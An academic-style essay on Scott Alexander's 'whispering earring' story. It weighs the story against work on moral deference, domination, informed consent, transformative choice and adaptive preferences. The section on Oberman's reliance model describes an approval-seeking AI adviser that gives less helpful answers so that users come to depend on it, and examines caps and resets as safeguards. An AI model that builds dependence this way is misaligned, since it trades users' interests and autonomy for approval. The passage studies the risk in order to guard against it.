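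Sarah McGrath discussed this difference in "The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference" (2009). Deference is "pure" when a person relies on someone else for the answer to the moral question itself, and not for the facts behind it, such as how sick the uncle is. Most people find this odd, even though, if some people know more about morality than others, taking their word should be as reasonable as consulting a timetable. McGrath thought this needed explaining, especially by those who believe there are moral facts to know.

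In "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009), Alison Hills imagined a woman named Eleanor who enjoys eating meat, realises that it raises moral questions, and asks a reliable friend instead of thinking about them. The friend says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes her. Hills was willing to grant that Eleanor now knows this, but thought she lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why something is wrong and to work out what follows in a similar case. Eleanor can't say whether the same objection applies to wearing leather. Hills also thought that a person acts well only if she does the right thing for the reasons that make it right, but Eleanor gives up meat because her friend said it was wrong.

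On Hills's view, the earring is a particularly bad adviser because it gives no reasons. A wise friend could explain why the uncle's visit matters more than the wedding, and the wearer might come to see it for herself. There is some evidence that people look for such explanations in an adviser. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 adults in Britain and the United States and showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Three chatbots answered each dilemma. The first recommended what the participant's values favoured and gave reasons drawn from those values. The second recommended the same thing for different reasons. The third reasoned from the participant's values but recommended the opposite. Participants chose the third 40% of the time, more often than either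 of the others.

Participants were also more willing to consult an adviser than to let one act for them. When Park and colleagues asked which of the three chatbots they would use for new tasks, they refused all three in 12% of choices about consulting and in 38% of choices about letting a chatbot act on their behalf. These choices were hypothetical, and the participants had only just encountered the chatbots. The earring's wearer never gets a separate choice about letting it act, because she agrees to hear advice and, over years, the earring moves on to directing her muscles.

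Linda Zagzebski has defended deference, including in religion and morality. Zagzebski (2010) argues that the monastic authority described in the Rule of St Benedict satisfies Raz's theses. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), she argues that a person who conscientiously judges that someone else is more likely to reach the truth has good reason to believe what that person believes, since refusing would mean going against her own judgement about whom to trust. Zagzebski (2023), in *A vallási autoritás modern kori védelme* ("A Modern Defense of Religious Authority"), grants her opponents' assumption that each person is the ultimate authority over herself, but denies that this rules out accepting the authority of others.

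This seems a strong answer to anyone who thinks deference is always a failure of self-government, though it doesn't give Eleanor the understanding she lacks. It also requires that the person can still reflect on her choice of authority. Under Benedict's Rule, a novice hears the Rule read three times during his first year, while he is still free to leave, and the abbot must ask the monks' advice before important decisions. So the monks have to keep using their judgement, even though they have promised to obey. The earring doesn't ask its wearer's opinion or repeat its first warning.

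### The kind master

Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997), against a common view, that people can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them. His example was a slave with a kindly master. The slave may do as he likes, but only because his master allows it, and nothing would stop the master from changing his mind. Pettit called this domination. A person dominates someone if he has the power to interfere in her choices arbitrarily, meaning that nothing forces him to take account of her interests and opinions. Pettit defined freedom as the absence of domination. In *Just Freedom* (2014), he made the same point about Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose doting husband lets her do almost anything, although the law would let him forbid it.

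Honest advice isn't interference, so Pettit wouldn't object to the early whispers. Later, the earring seems very much like a kind master, because it could make the wearer sign away her house or walk into the sea, and she depends on its goodwill not to.

Pettit thought that only an agent can dominate, so a flood can ruin a farmer without dominating him. If the earring is a tool with no will of its own, it can't dominate its wearer, even if it controls every muscle in her body. Alexander leaves open whether it has a will, since it can hold a conversation.

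Even a tool without a will can give someone else power over its user. In the story, the city's High Priest of Joy hands the earring to the sage when he asks for it. A long-term wearer who couldn't plan a day without it would be at the mercy of anyone able to take it from her. A maker who could secretly change a device's advice would dominate everyone who depended on it, even if he never did change it.

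The defender's best answer is that the earring, unlike a master, can't turn cruel. If that is true, the earring has no power to act against the wearer's interests, and the charge of domination fails. Pettit would still want to know what keeps the earring acting in her interests. He looked for protections that people can use against whoever has power over them, such as laws and the right to contest a decision. The wearer has none and must rely on the earring's nature. That may be enough for the earring in the story, but not for any device whose behaviour somebody can alter.

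### Is it easy to leave?

Unlike a slave, the wearer of the earring can quit, by taking it off. Some republicans think the ability to leave matters a great deal. Robert Taylor, in *Exit Left* (2017), argued that people can often escape domination by a spouse or an employer if leaving is easy and they have somewhere else to go. A cook with offers from three other restaurants has little to fear from a bullying manager, who must treat her decently or lose her.

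The threat of leaving protects the cook because it gives her manager a reason to treat her well. It doesn't protect the wearer, because the earring already treats her as well as it ever will. Leaving only gives her the life she would have without the earring. On the second day this is her old life, and she can return to it easily. Twenty years later she may own a shipping business that the earring built, and have a marriage in which it chose all her words. The earring would be as easy to take off as before, but living without it would be much harder, because she would have to run the business and talk to her husband without having learned how to do either.

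If the user can easily stop using the earring, that is a good answer to the charge of domination early on, but a weaker one as she comes to rely on it. This answer also assumes that she can still form the intention to stop, which affects whether she can withdraw her consent.

### A model of growing reliance

Adam Oberman of McGill University models this kind of drift mathematically in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026). He considers AI systems that can only give advice, which may seem safe because people can ignore them. He points out that a person can ignore advice in any single exchange, but the share of it she follows can change over the course of the relationship. He imagines a driver who asks an assistant for directions. They are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later follows them turn by turn and can't reconstruct the route alone.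 The paper is theoretical, and Oberman calls his equation for reliance a caricature.

In each round the adviser sends a message. The user follows it with probability e, which is her reliance, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Her reliance then changes according to this rule:

e(t+1) = (1 − d)e(t) + h(1 − e(t))

Here d is the rate at which reliance fades, so (1 − d)e(t) is the part of her reliance that remains. The second term is the reliance that the adviser's messages add. In it, h measures how strongly the messages build reliance, and 1 − e(t) is the share of her conduct that doesn't yet follow the advice. As this share shrinks, each message adds less.

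To see how this works, take some invented numbers, which are not Oberman's: h = 0.10, d = 0.02, and a user who begins with no reliance at all. After one round her reliance is 0.10. During the next round it fades to 0.098, and the messages add 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, which brings it to about 0.19. Continuing in this way gives:

| Rounds completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
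| Reliance | 0 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

Reliance levels off at h/(h + d), or about 0.83, where the messages add as much reliance as fades. It also builds much faster than it fades. If the adviser stopped building reliance after ten rounds, the user would need about 34 more rounds to lose half of the reliance she had gained.

### What she can still guarantee

Oberman measures the user's power by what she can guarantee herself, which is how well she could do, judged by the values she started with, if the adviser sent the worst possible messages. He describes this measure as a way to quantify Pettit's idea, because it depends on what the adviser could do to her, whether or not the adviser ever does it.

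In his simplest example, the user chooses each round between a hard task that she values and an easy one that she doesn't. Suppose the tasks are practising the violin and watching television, and that on her own she would practise every day. If her reliance, e, is 0.60, an adviser that always recommended television would keep her from practising on six days out of ten, so she can guarantee herself practice only 40% of the time. In this example the guarantee is always 1 − e.

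Suppose instead that the adviser always tells her to practise, and she practises every day, as she would have done alone. Oberman's overall measure of her loss subtracts the help a benevolent adviser actually provides. Here that help is worth 0.60 a round, which exactly cancels the lost guarantee, so her overall loss is zero. But the guarantee itself is still 0.40. Oberman writes that "kindness does not restore the guarantee," since the user couldn't resist if the kindness stopped.

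Pettit and the earring's defender could agree on all these numbers and still disagree about which matters. In Alexander's story, the guarantee is low because of what would happen if the wearer got advice that the earring will never give. The overall loss therefore seems the better guide, at least to how well the wearer's life goes. The guarantee matters much more if somebody could retrain the adviser or steal it.

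The calculation leaves out people who think about the advice they hear. Oberman's user either obeys or carries on as if she had heard nothing. A real driver told to turn left might guess that there is traffic ahead and pick a third route, and an early wearer often uses the earring in a similar way. Oberman shows that someone who can respond like this guarantees herself at least as much as his formulas allow. It is still unknown whether her guarantee falls steadily as her reliance grows. His results therefore apply best to someone who has already stopped weighing the advice.

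### Why long relationships differ from short ones

The model also covers an adviser with a reason to make its user dependent. Suppose the adviser is rewarded for users' approval, and users who rely on it more also rate its answers more highly. In each round, it can give its most helpful answer or a slightly less useful one that builds reliance. The less useful answer earns less approval now but a little more in every later round, so building reliance raises the adviser's total approval only after enough rounds.

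In Oberman's main example, the adviser loses 0.1 units of approval by giving that answer, and the reliance of a user who starts with none rises by 0.01. Reliance doesn't fade (d = 0), so the adviser gains an extra 0.01 units of approval in each later round. The adviser weights each round at 95% of the one before. If it gives the answer in the first of fifteen rounds, the other fourteen add a weighted total of about 0.097, slightly less than it lost. A sixteenth round brings the total to about 0.102. The adviser's best policy is therefore to build some reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but none in sessions of fifteen.

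The exact number depends on the values Oberman chose, but the reasoning is general. The same adviser, with the same reward, would behave differently if it expected a longer relationship with its user. If the relationship has no end and reliance doesn't fade, an adviser patient enough to invest in building reliance at all does so early and then stops. The more patient the adviser is, the closer it brings the user to complete reliance before stopping.

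The earring has no such incentive, since it doesn't seek its wearer's approval. But reliance can grow without one, because h measures only the effect of the messages. A year of perfect breakfast advice would presumably make the wearer more reliant, whatever the earring's aims. In Oberman's model, a message can build reliance even by recommending what the user was going to do anyway. A user who checked each message for signs that it was steering her away from her plans would find nothing wrong with that one.

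### Caps and resets

For the same reason, Oberman thinks a safety check done once, before people start using the adviser, offers little protection. The check might correctly establish that nobody relies on the adviser yet, but the adviser's messages then lead people to rely on it. He examines two safeguards that would keep working while people use the adviser.

A cap keeps the user's reliance below a fixed level whatever happens in the conversation, which limits how much of her guarantee she can lose. It has to come from outside the relationship. The reader who proposed wearing the earring only a day or two each week was in effect proposing a cap, but he would have had to enforce it himself, and the earring would have been influencing his will for part of every week.

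A cap doesn't undo harm that has already happened. In another of Oberman's examples, the user starts in a good situation and a harmful adviser keeps pushing her toward a bad one that she can never leave, as if urging her to sell a farm she couldn't buy back. With reliance capped at 0.05, the adviser has a 5% chance of succeeding each round, so after fifty rounds the probability that she is still in the good situation is only about 8%.

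A reset returns the user's reliance to a starting level at regular intervals, for example by wiping the adviser's memory. If resets come often enough, the adviser has no incentive to build reliance. But they don't limit how far reliance can rise between resets. With h at 0.10 and no fading, reliance could reach about 0.77 by the last round of a fifteen-round session. Wiping the adviser's memory also doesn't erase the user's, so if she already trusts the adviser, she will begin the next session with high reliance. Both safeguards have drawbacks, because a cap limits good influence along with bad, and an adviser that forgets its user loses knowledge that may have helped her.

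### What the model leaves out

Oberman treats reliance as a single number, though people often trust an adviser about money but ignore its advice about love. He also holds the user's values fixed and leaves changes in them to future work. If the violinist came to prefer television because of what her adviser told her, the model would still count each evening without practice as a loss, and it couldn't show how her preference had changed.

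For the earring, the more serious omission is atrophy, the decline of a person's abilities through disuse. In the model, whenever the user doesn't follow the advice, she acts as well as she did before she had an adviser. Oberman acknowledges that this assumption is unrealistic, and that neither a cap nor a reset would prevent the decline. A reset could bring the violinist's reliance back to zero and return every decision to her, but if she had forgotten how to plan her own practice, she would be free to ignore the adviser and still be worse off without it than before she first used it.

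## Does one warning make consent to an irreversible change informed?

The earring did tell its wearer, before she began, that she would do better without it, as the defence's second premise states. But this protects her autonomy only if hearing the warning and keeping the earring on amounts to informed consent to what follows, including the loss of her ability to plan a day. Doctors, judges and philosophers have argued for decades about what a person must know before she can consent to a change in her own body, and their standards are a fair test of the warning.

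Consent normally involves two parties, and people don't give consent to a tool before using it. If the earring is a mere tool, whoever hands it over has a duty to explain its effects, much as a drug's manufacturer has to list its side effects. If the earring has a mind, as its conversation suggests, the earring itself has that duty, but the wearer needs the same information in either case.

### Authorising a change and going along with it

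Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's influential account of consent, in the chapter "The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence" of *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), distinguishes autonomous authorisation from legally effective consent. A person gives an autonomous authorisation when she intentionally authorises someone to do something, with substantial understanding and largely free of other people's control. Effective consent is whatever satisfies the rules of a hospital or a legal system. Their example is Carol, a nineteen-year-old who gives a kidney to her badly injured twin. She has expected this for years and discusses it in detail with the transplant team. But nobody under twenty-one can consent to surgery in her state, so her authorisation is autonomous but not legally effective.

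The essayist who defended the earring in 2026 excuses its failure to meet modern medical standards on the grounds that the city in the story need not share them. This is a fair reply about effective consent, since rules on witnesses and waiting periods vary from place to place. But it does not address autonomous authorisation, which depends on what the wearer understands and intends, wherever she lives.

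Faden and Beauchamp also think that authorising something takes more than going along with it. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal, for example, hasn't given permission for it. To authorise an act, a person must knowingly lend it her authority and accept some responsibility for the outcome. In Scott Alexander's story, the wearer merely "ignores the advice" to take the earring off, and ignoring a warning doesn't by itself authorise the harm it describes.

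A defender could call her silence tacit consent, like that of a patient who doesn't protest when a nurse approaches with a syringe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, even critics of "presumed" consent accept this example, because by convention the patient's silence means agreement. But no convention makes leaving an earring in count as agreeing to let it move your muscles.

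Faden and Beauchamp do allow for very broad authorisations. A patient can autonomously authorise her doctor to make every decision about her treatment. So, under their theory, someone who knew that the earring would end up running her life could authorise that too.

Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), treat consent as a waiver of some of the claims people already have against one another, such as the claim not to be cut open. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* adopts their view and stresses that each waiver covers only particular actions and contexts. A patient who lets a surgeon remove her appendix hasn't waived her claim against losing her gallbladder. The wearer who keeps the earring on has presumably waived her claim not to have a voice in her ear commenting on her decisions. Her claim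 to an intact brain is much weightier, and she was never asked to waive it.

In a 2003 article, however, O'Neill proposed giving patients only a limited amount of accurate information, with easy ways to get more and to withdraw their consent later. This standard is easier for the earring to meet, since it let the sage question it for two hours. Perhaps a curious wearer could ask what the warning meant.

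### What a patient has to be able to weigh

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the United Kingdom's Supreme Court explained why doctors can't leave it to patients to ask about risks. Nadine Montgomery was pregnant and had diabetes. Her obstetrician knew of a 9 to 10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during birth, but didn't mention it. The complication occurred, and her son was severely injured. Montgomery had told her doctor that she was anxious about the birth but hadn't asked about this risk. The court thought it unrealistic to expect such questions from a patient "who may not know that there is anything to ask about". A patient who knows less about the risks is less able to ask about them, even though she needs the information more.

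The court held that a doctor must take reasonable care to make her patient aware of the material risks of a treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. Whether a risk is material therefore depends on more than its probability. The judges cited an Australian case about a woman who was already blind in one eye and faced a risk of blindness in the other, which would have mattered less to someone with two good eyes.

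McLellan didn't mention the risk of shoulder dystocia because she believed that most women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean, and that this would usually be against their interests. The court allowed doctors to withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health, but not to stop her from making a choice they consider unwise. An adviser can therefore want only what is best for someone and still fail to get her informed consent.

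By this test, the wasting of the neocortex is about as material as a risk can be. It would matter even to the essayist, who is happy for something else to do his thinking but would prefer, other things being equal, that the process didn't destroy his brain. A doctor may leave out the risks if a patient says she doesn't want to hear them. A wearer could make the same request, but the earring never offers to tell her the details in the first place.

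### What the whisper leaves out

Philosophers who analyse consent usually break it into elements. Bioethics Today's *The Idea of a “Standard View” of Informed Consent* lists seven: competence, voluntariness, disclosure, recommendation, understanding, decision and authorisation. It counts recommendation and disclosure separately because someone can know what her doctor recommends without knowing why. "Better for you if you take me off" is a recommendation. The table compares this warning with what a surgeon might tell a runner who wants a knee operation the surgeon advises against. The medical details are invented.

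| | The surgeon | The earring |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Don't have the operation | Take the earring off |
| Cost | The knee may stay stiff for life | Not named |
| Mechanism | Scar tissue forms around the joint | Not explained |
| Probability | About one patient in ten | Not given |
| Alternatives | Physiotherapy, or leaving the knee alone | Life without the earring, with no description of it |
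| Chance to reconsider | A second appointment before the operation | The earring never repeats the suggestion |

The word "better" implies that wearing the earring has some cost, or at least that something else would be preferable. But the wearer can't tell whether the harm is as minor as a sore earlobe or as serious as losing most of her brain. She might guess that she would get bored, or that other people would envy her. If she knew how the damage came about, she could watch for it, for example by planning every Sunday by herself and taking the earring off when this became difficult.

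The missing probability matters even though the earring is always right, because the wearer hears the warning before any other advice, when she has least reason to believe it. By the time its later advice has proved reliable, the earring no longer repeats the warning. She may remember it and realise that it was probably true as well, but she can't tell whether it still is. After ten years, with a business she can't run alone, removing the earring might be worse for her than leaving it on. She can't learn which is better from the earring's silence, because it wouldn't repeat the warning in either case.

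Someone who rejects an infallible adviser's conclusion needs the details behind it much more than someone who follows it. If the best doctor in the world tells a patient "don't do it" and she declines the operation, she may not need to know about scar tissue. If she has the operation anyway, she will have to live with the stiff knee. Every long-term wearer rejected the earring's advice, and so had to live with a harm that it hadn't described.

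### How little does she need to understand?

These standards may be too demanding. In *Informed Consent* (2021), Millum and Bromwich cite a survey of American cancer patients in drug trials. In the survey, 29% wrongly agreed that researchers had already proved the trial treatment to be the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure. Most (64%) did not recognise that joining the trial carried risks beyond those of ordinary treatment. If consent is valid only when people understand everything researchers ought to tell them, much medical research takes place without valid consent.

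Millum and Bromwich conclude that consent requires much less understanding than most people suppose. In an earlier article (Millum and Bromwich 2018), they say a person has to understand only that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. In their view, she doesn't have to understand the risks. The earring's wearer can refuse, because the whisper tells her how.

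It is less clear that the wearer knows what she is consenting to. Millum and Bromwich imagine a patient whose doctor wants to take a sample of his arm muscle and asks whether she may insert a needle. He pictures a hypodermic needle, but the doctor means a much wider one called a gun needle. If he took her to mean any medical needle, he has consented to the gun needle, however much it surprises him, but not if he took her to mean only a hypodermic. Similarly, a wearer may expect advice of any kind, or only sentences that she can think about. If she expects only sentences, her consent doesn't cover clicks that move her muscles.

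Millum and Bromwich have a stricter view of what the other party has to disclose. They describe a cancer patient, Miguel, who is considering an experimental injection. In one version, his doctor tells him about risks A and B, and nobody yet knows that the injection also carries risk C. In another, she knows about C but doesn't tell him. Miguel has the same information in both versions, but his consent seems valid only in the first. They explain this by saying that a doctor who withholds a fact she has reason to think relevant takes control of a decision that belongs to her patient.

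So the theory that requires the least understanding from the wearer may give the strongest objection to an earring that knows what it does to brains. Alexander doesn't say that it knows. If it doesn't, it is like Miguel's doctor when nobody has discovered risk C, and the wearer's consent might be valid. But it has correctly advised every wearer to take it off, which it would be unlikely to do by luck.

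The earring's silence about the wasted brains can dispose a wearer to keep it, even though it has just advised her not to. The defender can fairly reply that this is an odd accusation, since a doctor who hides a risk usually wants her patient to say yes. But Millum and Bromwich's explanation depends on whether the doctor's silence disposes the patient to decide one way rather than another, not on what the doctor wants. A wearer who would have thrown the earring into the sea if she had heard about the brains kept it because she hadn't heard. This is harder to say of someone who would have kept it anyway, and someone who had already learned about the brains from the priests could give valid consent without any warning.

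### Is the cost too disputed to describe?

The essayist takes the warning to be about personal identity. He suggests that the earring gives a brief hint instead of an explanation because it knows that philosophers dispute whether its wearer survives, and it can't settle the question for her.

But the dispute is about whether the wearer survives the change, and the change itself is a matter of fact. The priests who prepare the bodies can see that the neocortex has wasted away, whatever they think about personal identity. Surgeons face a similar problem when treating Jehovah's Witnesses, many of whom refuse blood transfusions on religious grounds. A surgeon can explain that an operation will probably require donated blood without deciding whether God forbids it. The patient answers that question for herself, and she needs to know about the blood to do so. The earring could similarly have told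 its wearer that it would gradually take over her thinking and that people disagree about whether she would survive this.

The earring tells the wearer that she would be better off without it, and what it says is always true. A neutral adviser would have left that judgment to her, so the whisper doesn't sound like a hint about an unsettled question either. The essayist can answer that "better for you" means better by the values she has now. That may well be what the earring means, but she can't know that from eight words.

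### Believing the warning and doubting it

Suppose Ana and Bea each put on the earring, hear its warning, and keep wearing it. Ana believes the warning, so she knowingly chooses what is worse for her. Bea doesn't believe it, so she doesn't understand what she is agreeing to. If every wearer is like Ana or Bea, one might conclude that nobody who keeps the earring on gives good consent.

But choosing what is worse for oneself doesn't make consent invalid. The judges in *Montgomery* cite an earlier opinion in which Lord Templeman accepted that a patient may even make "an unbalanced and irrational judgment" about treatment. Ana may be like someone who stays up for one more episode knowing she will regret it in the morning. She may plan to wear the earring for only a week. Or she may think that life without it would be better but life with it would be good enough.

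Ana may also keep the earring on for someone else's sake. The warning concerns only what is better for her, so if she has a sick daughter and no money, she can believe it fully and still have an excellent reason to keep the earring on. Like Carol, who gave up a kidney for her sister, Ana is willing to make a sacrifice, but unlike Carol, she doesn't know what she is giving up. If she will lose the ability to work out for herself what her daughter needs, knowing this might change her mind. The earring is also an awkward way to help a child, because it will do so only as far as this makes Ana happier.

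Bea's doubts are reasonable too, since it is hard to know whether to trust an earring that tells people not to wear it. If she tests its advice for a month, she will collect excellent evidence that the earring is reliable, and therefore that its first piece of advice was right. She then has to decide again, now with Ana's beliefs and a month's habit of listening. So whether a wearer believes the warning can change over time, and the most important decision may come well after the first day, when the earring won't repeat the warning.

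Doubting a warning may not make someone uninformed, either. In another version of Miguel's case, his doctor carefully explains the risks of the injection, and a week later he tells her that it must be safe because she is a doctor. Faden and Beauchamp would probably say he lacks substantial understanding. On Millum and Bromwich's account, his consent can still be valid because she told him the facts and left him to use them. This reasoning doesn't apply to Bea, because the earring gave her no facts to disbelieve.

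A well-informed Ana could consent to the earring, as long as someone other than the earring informed her. The choice between Ana and Bea therefore doesn't show that such consent is impossible.

### Choices that change the chooser

Perhaps no warning could have been enough. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul imagines someone with a single chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already become vampires tell her that they love their new lives, but that she can't understand what it is like until she joins them. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person has to undergo it to know what it is like, and personally transformative if it also changes what she cares about most. Having a first child can be transformative in both ways.

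Such choices are a problem for the usual theory of rational choice, on which people should compare how good each outcome would be for them. Someone deciding whether to become a vampire can't imagine the outcome, and she would judge it by values she doesn't yet have. Paul suggests that she ask herself whether she wants to discover what the new life is like. This works well enough for parenthood but less well for the earring, because a late-stage wearer may no longer be able to reflect on what she has discovered.

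Critics of Paul think people can make such choices in a more ordinary way. Elizabeth Harman argued in 2015 that people can rely on testimony, and that someone who has never had a child can learn from parents that having one would probably be good for her, even if she can't imagine it. The city's records offer similar testimony about the earring. It is very favourable, though how much weight a contented wearer's report deserves is a separate question.

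Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposed that a person facing such a choice should weigh the values of her present self together with those she has held or will hold at other times. As an invented example that leaves out past values, suppose a woman who has just heard the whisper rates life with the earring at 2 out of 10 and life without it at 6. Her later self will rate life with the earring at 9 if she keeps it, and life without it at 6 if she takes it off. With equal weights, keeping the earring scores 5.5 and removing it scores 6, so she should take it off. If her later self counts three times as much as her present self, keeping it scores 7.25 and removing it still scores 6, so she should leave it on.

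Pettigrew doesn't prescribe one correct set of weights, so the woman has to choose her own. His method is also hard to apply to someone who may end up unable to rate anything. But it shows that the warning is ambiguous. "Better for you" could mean better by her present values, her later values or some mixture of them, and she might take the earring off on one reading and keep it on another.

Even if Paul is right, the earring should have explained what it could. A woman deciding whether to have a child can't know what motherhood will be like, but her doctor can still tell her about the risk of shoulder dystocia.

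### How doctors handle changes of this kind

Doctors who offer psychedelic therapy face a similar difficulty. Psilocybin, the active drug in magic mushrooms, can produce experiences that patients find impossible to describe, and some people report lasting changes in their outlook. Researchers usually meet with a patient several times to prepare her for the drug. In 2021 William Smith and Dominic Sisti proposed that doctors should tell patients about possible changes to their personality and values as well as the usual medical risks.

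Such a patient doesn't know what the experience will be like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts to explain how she can still consent. Keren and Lev think her consent is valid as long as she knows that her comprehension is poor and suspends judgement accordingly. Villiger, and Kious and colleagues, think she can knowingly prefer the treatment despite her ignorance. All these accounts require her to know that there is something important she doesn't understand. An earring that told its wearer, "You can't imagine what I will do to you," would have met this requirement better than the actual one did.

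A different comparison is deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes implanted in a patient's brain deliver electrical pulses that can relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. In 2004 Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a Dutch patient whose stimulator let him move again but also made him manic, so that he spent recklessly and ran up large debts. When his doctors switched it off, the mania went away and his judgement returned, but he was confined to bed. While it was off, they asked him how he wanted to live, and he chose to have it on and stay in a psychiatric hospital.

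This man agreed to a treatment that impaired his judgement, and few people would deny that he made the decision himself. He had already lived with and without the treatment, and his doctors could stop it so that he was able to compare the two. Taking out the earring doesn't restore a late-stage wearer's neocortex, so she could not make the same comparison.

### A consent that lasts for decades

Consent can remain valid after a person loses the ability to withdraw it. A patient under general anaesthetic can't change her mind during a two-hour operation, but she knew beforehand that she would be unconscious, for about how long, and what the surgeon would do. She will also be able to complain when she wakes up. The wearer, by contrast, agreed to advice on her decisions without a description of the later stages or a date on which she would recover her judgement.

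The defender may answer that the wearer consents repeatedly. She can take the earring off on any morning, so each morning that she leaves it in, she consents again, and she is better informed than she was the first time because she has seen more of what it does. She notices the clicks when they begin and finds them disconcerting, so if she keeps wearing the earring, she has arguably accepted them too.

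This is the best case for treating her consent as informed, and it seems right about the early years. Its weakness is that she learns only from her daily experience, which includes the excellent breakfasts but not the condition of her brain. Her ability to judge this evidence is also declining. By the time she can see that she has trouble planning a day without help, she may be unable to do much about it.

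In "Big Decisions" (2006), Edna Ullmann-Margalit distinguished opting from drifting. Someone who opts makes a life-changing, irrevocable choice fully aware of what she is doing, as when she emigrates for good. Someone who drifts makes an equally great change in small steps, without noticing that she faced a choice. A man may take a summer job in another city, renew his lease a few times, and by fifty have settled there permanently. A wearer can drift in the same way from advice about careers to advice about breakfast, and then to the clicks. She may willingly accept each step without ever considering where the steps lead.

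Medical ethics protects people from some of this by letting them withdraw. A volunteer in a study may leave at any time, whatever she signed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that patients may be able to give up some rights, such as the right to hear about risks, but perhaps not the right to revoke consent to an intrusion on their bodies. The earring leaves its wearer this right but gradually removes her ability to use it. Whether she could knowingly give up that ability, as someone might try to sell himself into slavery, is partly a question about paternalism.

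### Deciding in advance for a later self

In an advance directive, a competent person sets out how doctors should treat her if she loses the capacity to decide. Some people also agree in advance to take part in research after they develop dementia, without knowing what the studies will be. *Advance research directives* considers dealing with this ignorance by letting consent be valid regardless of how much a person understands. But even someone who signs such a directive knows that she is planning for a time when her mind has failed, whereas nothing the earring tells its wearer suggests that she is doing so.

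The best-known dispute about advance directives concerns Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. A medical student who visited her thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. She painted the same simple picture every day and seemed to enjoy her mystery novels, though she skipped around in them at random. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin supposed that Margo, while still well, had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other serious illness if she developed dementia. He asked what doctors should do if she caught pneumonia.

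Dworkin thought doctors should respect Margo's directive and let her die. He distinguished experiential interests, such as the pleasure she gets from painting, from critical interests, which concern what she thinks makes her life as a whole good. Only the earlier Margo could form a view about her critical interests, and Dworkin held that her autonomy gave her the right to decide for her later self. Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that people who sign directives often know little about what dementia will be like for them, and may not realise that they could still enjoy their lives. She thought doctors should give more weight to Margo as she is now, since their decision would harm or benefit her.

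A cautious person might put on the earring but leave written instructions for her family to remove it if she ever stopped making her own decisions, even if she seemed content. Dworkin would have good reason to support her instructions. Dresser would want to know what would happen to the contented woman once her family removed the earring and she had to live with a ruined brain.

Most wearers leave no such instructions, and Dworkin would find little to respect in their having once ignored a one-sentence warning. Dresser would give most weight to their present good, which by then may well depend on the earring. Leaving it on could be the kindest thing to do, but their consent on the first day wouldn't be the reason.

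## If the user has no regrets, has she lost anything?

Even without relying on the wearer's first-day consent, a defender of the earring can appeal to how things turned out. People often judge a risky decision, such as moving abroad, by whether they are glad of it ten years later, and the earring's wearers seem to be glad of theirs. If no wearer ever wished she had done otherwise, it may seem presumptuous for anyone else to say she lost something.

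### What the wearers regretted

A 2026 essay defending the earring treats the chronicle in Scott Alexander's story as strong evidence in the earring's favour, because no recorded wearer regretted following its advice and all who disobeyed it regretted doing so. But the essay needs to show that wearers were glad to have kept the earring on, which is different from being glad they followed a particular piece of advice, such as what to eat for breakfast.

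If the chroniclers counted the earring's first whisper, which told the wearer to take it off, as advice, then every long-term wearer came to regret ignoring it. A wearer could regret this without regretting anything the earring told her afterwards, just as a man can wish he had never joined the army and still think he was right to obey his sergeant. In that case, anyone who took the earring off at once was following its advice, so she had no regrets. If the chroniclers didn't count the whisper, their records don't show whether anyone regretted keeping the earring on or taking it off.

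The defender can fairly answer that rich, well-loved people with happy families probably don't wish their lives had gone differently. But if they did, it would be hard to find out. By the late stage the earring directs the movements of the wearer's mouth and aims to make her happy, so she won't complain if complaining would make her less happy. The essayist himself allows that the wearers may have been unable to express regret.

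They may also have been unable to feel regret, which requires a person to compare what happened with what would have happened if she had chosen differently. In 2004 Nathalie Camille and colleagues had people play a gambling game in which they chose one of two wheels and sometimes also saw what the other would have paid. Healthy players who had won a small sum felt worse when they saw that the other wheel would have paid much more. Patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, enjoyed winning and disliked losing, but the other wheel's result made little difference to how they felt.

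A wearer whose whole neocortex has wasted away is presumably in a worse position than these patients, so her lack of regret wouldn't show whether she has lost anything. This doesn't apply to someone in her first few months with the earring, who can still compare her life with the one she had before.

### Learning to like what one has

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), called preferences formed this way adaptive preferences. They adjust to what a person can get, without her noticing or intending it. Elster contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want less, which he thought compatible with autonomy.

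Martha Nussbaum gave a more serious example in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She had met severely malnourished women in southern India whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they had apparently felt no anger about their situation, because they had known nothing else. Nussbaum concluded that satisfaction is a poor measure of how well people are doing. She proposed asking instead what they are able to do and be. Her list of essential abilities includes practical reason, the ability to form a view of what is good and plan one's life by it.

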